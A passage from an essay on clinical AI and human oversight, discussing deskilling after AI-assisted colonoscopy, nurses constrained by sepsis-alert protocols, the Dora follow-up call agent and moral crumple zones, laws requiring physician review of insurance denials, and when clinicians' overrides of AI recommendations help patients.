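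The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the whole fall, then in about one patient in seventeen these doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

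Critics doubted that the AI was the cause. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI before its introduction may have differed from those examined without it afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer growths because the extra work tired them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, a habit they might drop as quickly as they had picked it up.

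For the patient, though, a lost habit of attention and a lost skill have the same result. A hospital can watch for either by having its doctors do some examinations without AI and comparing their detection rates over time. If the AI helps, those examinations would be a little less accurate, and patients ought to know about it.

The colonoscopy study measured visual detection, which is quite different from moral judgement. No comparable study shows that doctors become worse at judging what a patient would want after years of using a system like METHAD. It is reasonable to fear a similar decline, but moral judgement might decline more slowly because doctors practise it in conversations without software. The decline might also be harder to notice, since there is no detection rate to measure.

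### Nurses and the sepsis alarm

Nurses often work with software that someone else chose, under rules that require them to act on its alerts. The most common example is alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because early treatment saves lives, hospitals use programs that monitor patients' records for signs of sepsis, and many hospitals require staff to follow a protocol when the program raises an alarm.

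Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described one such alarm to Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal in *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023). Her patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does, and Beebe thought the alarm was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she faced discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, although this carried some risk of infection and added to his bill.

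*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Associated Press, 2025) describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency department nurse in Henderson, Nevada. The computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart discovered that the man was on dialysis, so his body could not get rid of the extra fluid. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. A doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in and ordered a slow infusion instead.

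Both nurses knew a limit of the system, interpreted its output correctly and resisted automation bias, as overseers are meant to under Article 14, but they lacked authority. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. Hart's patient was protected because the person with authority happened to be standing close enough to hear.

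These two accounts come mainly from the nurses' side, and nurses who wrongly ignored an alarm have less reason to call a newspaper. But independent evidence shows that such alarms can be very unreliable. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked a model from the records company Epic against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 of them. Only 843 of these patients, or 12 per cent, had sepsis, so a nurse who doubted every alarm would have been right about seven times in eight. The model also missed 1,709 patients who had sepsis. Epic later revised the model, and the two nurses' hospitals may not have used it.

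Hospitals have reasons to require a doctor's approval, since doctors carry legal responsibility for treatment and a second opinion catches some mistakes. But in both hospitals, the protocol went ahead unless somebody senior stopped it, so it continued while the nurse tried to find a doctor. A hospital could instead let the nurse pause steps that may do harm, such as giving fluid, until a doctor has looked at the patient.

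A supplier could comply fully with Article 14 without changing Beebe's position. The Article lets "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" override the output, and her hospital could assign oversight to doctors while still requiring her to put the needle in.

### Dora and the moral crumple zone

A clinician can also lose control over software because it works faster than anyone can follow. Dora is an automated agent that telephones patients after routine treatment, most often cataract surgery, and decides who needs to see a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) examined whether its use in Britain's National Health Service was ethically acceptable. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora. The research team, which included employees of Dora's maker, Ufonia, held four workshops and reported interim results.

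Dora seems to work well. In a study that compared its recommendations after cataract surgery with an eye doctor's, it identified 94 per cent of the patients the doctor would have flagged and correctly cleared 86 per cent of the rest. In ordinary use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60 per cent) no longer needed an appointment.

Kaas and colleagues used an ethics assurance case, which is an argument that a system is acceptable, with evidence for each step. Their test, which comes from Scanlon and Rawls, is that nobody affected by the system should be able to reasonably object to it. For autonomy, the test has five parts. The system should not deceive people or nudge them into behaviour they would not rationally endorse, and it should decide on grounds they would consider relevant. People should also be able to give informed consent to its use and to intervene when necessary.

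Dora did well on the criteria for deception and relevant grounds. The team was unsure whether it nudged clinicians, for instance by affecting how they read patients' data. The clearest problems concerned consent and intervention. The hospital decides to use Dora, and individual clinicians generally have no say. They can intervene at the start, but much less once Dora has its list of patients, because it may call 80 people at the same time. If each call lasted ten minutes, a doctor would need more than thirteen hours to listen to them all, so supervising Dora properly would mean giving up the speed the hospital bought it for.

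The team did not conclude that this was wrong. Clinicians' autonomy was already more limited than one might expect, because departments, regions and national bodies set many protocols that individual doctors can't refuse. Dora might add little to those limits. This is a fair point about professional life, but it treats existing practice as the standard. A new system that a nurse can't question isn't acceptable merely because she already has to follow protocols she disagrees with.

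More seriously, Kaas and colleagues warn that frontline clinicians who work with Dora could become "moral crumple zones". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term for people who absorb responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

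The team found that the law was unclear on how far such a clinician would be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for departing from a right one. Suppose Dora clears a woman after cataract surgery, and the patient later loses sight in the treated eye. The patient's lawyer may ask why the doctor relied on a machine. But if the doctor called back every patient Dora cleared, her manager would ask why the clinic was not saving time.

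A nominal right to overrule can make the crumple zone worse, because it lets the hospital say that the doctor was free to intervene, even if she would have had to hear 80 conversations at once. Without that right, everyone can see that the hospital chose the system and should answer for it. Van den Hoven feared that nobody would be responsible, but a nominal right to overrule can also leave the wrong person responsible.

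Dora also benefits some people and burdens others. Hospitals and the developer could expect financial benefits, and there was good evidence that Dora was convenient for patients. Benefits to clinicians, such as less routine work and more time for difficult cases, depended on what managers did with the time saved. Clinicians might burn out faster if they saw only difficult cases, and trainees might lose the simple calls they learn from. The team had studied risks to patients and companies more thoroughly than risks to clinicians, and it called for clearer lines of responsibility.

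### Rules that reserve the decision for a person

Some American states have regulated how insurers refuse cover. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not an algorithm alone, may refuse or delay cover because treatment is not medically necessary. Arizona's law, effective from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

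The Arizona wording addresses a weakness in rules that only require a human reviewer, which someone can satisfy by approving hundreds of refusals a day. Janhonen and colleagues call this "decision substitution", where a company sells a product as support, but its users are under such pressure to be productive that the product makes the decision. They add that if no human could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, adopting it is substitution too. Their example is a program that sends a patient home for physiotherapy because she can't walk on level ground, but has no record that she lives up several flights of stairs. They cite a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan.

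Independent judgement is hard to prove, though. A regulator can measure how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the algorithm, but can't tell from either number that a reviewer thought about the patient. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each refusal plainly did not. These laws protect patients against insurers, so they would not have given Beebe or Hart any more authority on their own wards.

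International guidance is broader and weaker. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) makes protecting human autonomy the first of its six principles and calls for people to remain in control of medical decisions. The organisation's 2024 guidance on large AI models that handle text and images keeps the same principles. The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, says in its statement, revised in October 2025, that a physician should stay "in the loop". None of these documents binds a hospital, but a doctor in a dispute with her employer can use them to show that her profession expects her to judge for herself.

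A doctors' association naturally prefers rules that keep doctors in charge, since these protect the profession's autonomy. Whether they also protect the moral judgement of everyone at the bedside depends on who needs whose permission. The physician in the loop may be the one who would not let a nurse dismiss a false alarm.

### When the clinician is wrong

Patients can also die because clinicians ignore good advice. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined another sepsis system, TREWS. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before treatment. Those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. The study was not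 randomised, and clinicians who respond quickly may give better care in other ways. But if even half of the difference came from the prompt response, ignoring an alert would be a serious matter.

Doctors also fail to benefit from good advice they could easily get. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 per cent, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions and never seen its best answer, while others presumably saw the right diagnosis and kept their own. Language models have become much better since, so ignoring them in cases like these probably does more harm now.

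A little arithmetic shows when overrides help. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right. A clinician overrules a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the right ones. If each override turns a wrong decision into a right one or the reverse, and all mistakes are equally bad, her overrides improve matters when:

a × (1 − p) > b × p

Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If a doctor overrules 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 30 of the 900 right ones, the number of mistakes falls from 100 to 70. If she overrules 90 of the right ones instead, it rises to 130, even though she still catches most of the program's errors. For her overruling to benefit patients overall, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. The required ratio rises with the program's accuracy, and if the program is right 99% of the time, she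 has to be more than 99 times as likely.

Whether overrides help also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the two are seldom equally bad. Only 12 per cent of the Epic model's alarms were true, but overruling them can still do more harm than good. Suppose a hospital considers missing one case of sepsis 20 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test. If a nurse dismisses a share a of the false alarms and a share b of the true ones, her overrides help only if 0.88 × a is greater than 0.12 × b × 20. She must therefore dismiss false alarms more than about 2.7 times as readily as true ones. A hospital could reasonably insist on the blood test and accept that most of the tests will be unnecessary.

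The figure of 20 is a moral judgement that the hospital should be able to defend, and it holds only for an average patient. The protocol was written for people whose kidneys work. For Hart's patient, the treatment was itself dangerous, so it could no longer be treated as a harmless precaution against a missed infection. A nurse who can tell which assumption has failed is in a much better position to overrule the alarm than one who only feels that it is wrong, and a hospital can ask her to name the assumption without asking her to prove the program mistaken.

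The formula also requires a record of which recommendations were right. Laboratory results and the course of the illness eventually provide a rough record for sepsis, but not for decisions to end life support. The evidence that doctors wrongly ignore good advice therefore supports stricter limits on overruling a diagnosis than on overruling a recommendation about how to act on it.

### What it takes to use the right

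Janhonen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both care and patients' outcomes, so hospitals have good reason to want staff to use it and to set targets for that use. But counting every override as a failure penalises justified overrides too, and nurses who have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the system will learn to agree with it.

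When a decision is serious, hospitals could ask clinicians for a short reason whether they accept or override the recommendation, then check a sample of both for harm. Recording only the overrides would make it look as if only the clinicians who disagree make mistakes. If staff override one kind of alert nine times in ten and patients do well, the alert needs changing, but if patients do badly, the staff need to know.

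Doctors need time to use the right to overrule the program, and hospitals are most likely to leave out this part of the right because time costs money. If a doctor receives 40 recommendations on a shift and needs five minutes to check each one properly, checking them all takes more than three hours. A hospital that bought the program to manage with fewer doctors has in effect decided that she will not check most of them. It would be more honest for the hospital to say which recommendations she may accept without checking, and to take responsibility for those.

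For the rest, the AI Act's two-person rule for face recognition would be a sensible model. Before a team ends life support on advice that includes a program's prediction, two clinicians could each record their own reasons, at least one of them before seeing the prediction. This would take perhaps twenty minutes, which the team can usually spare. The rule would not suit sepsis, where a twenty-minute delay may matter more than a second opinion and a nurse like Hart mostly needs permission to stop the drip while somebody fetches a doctor.
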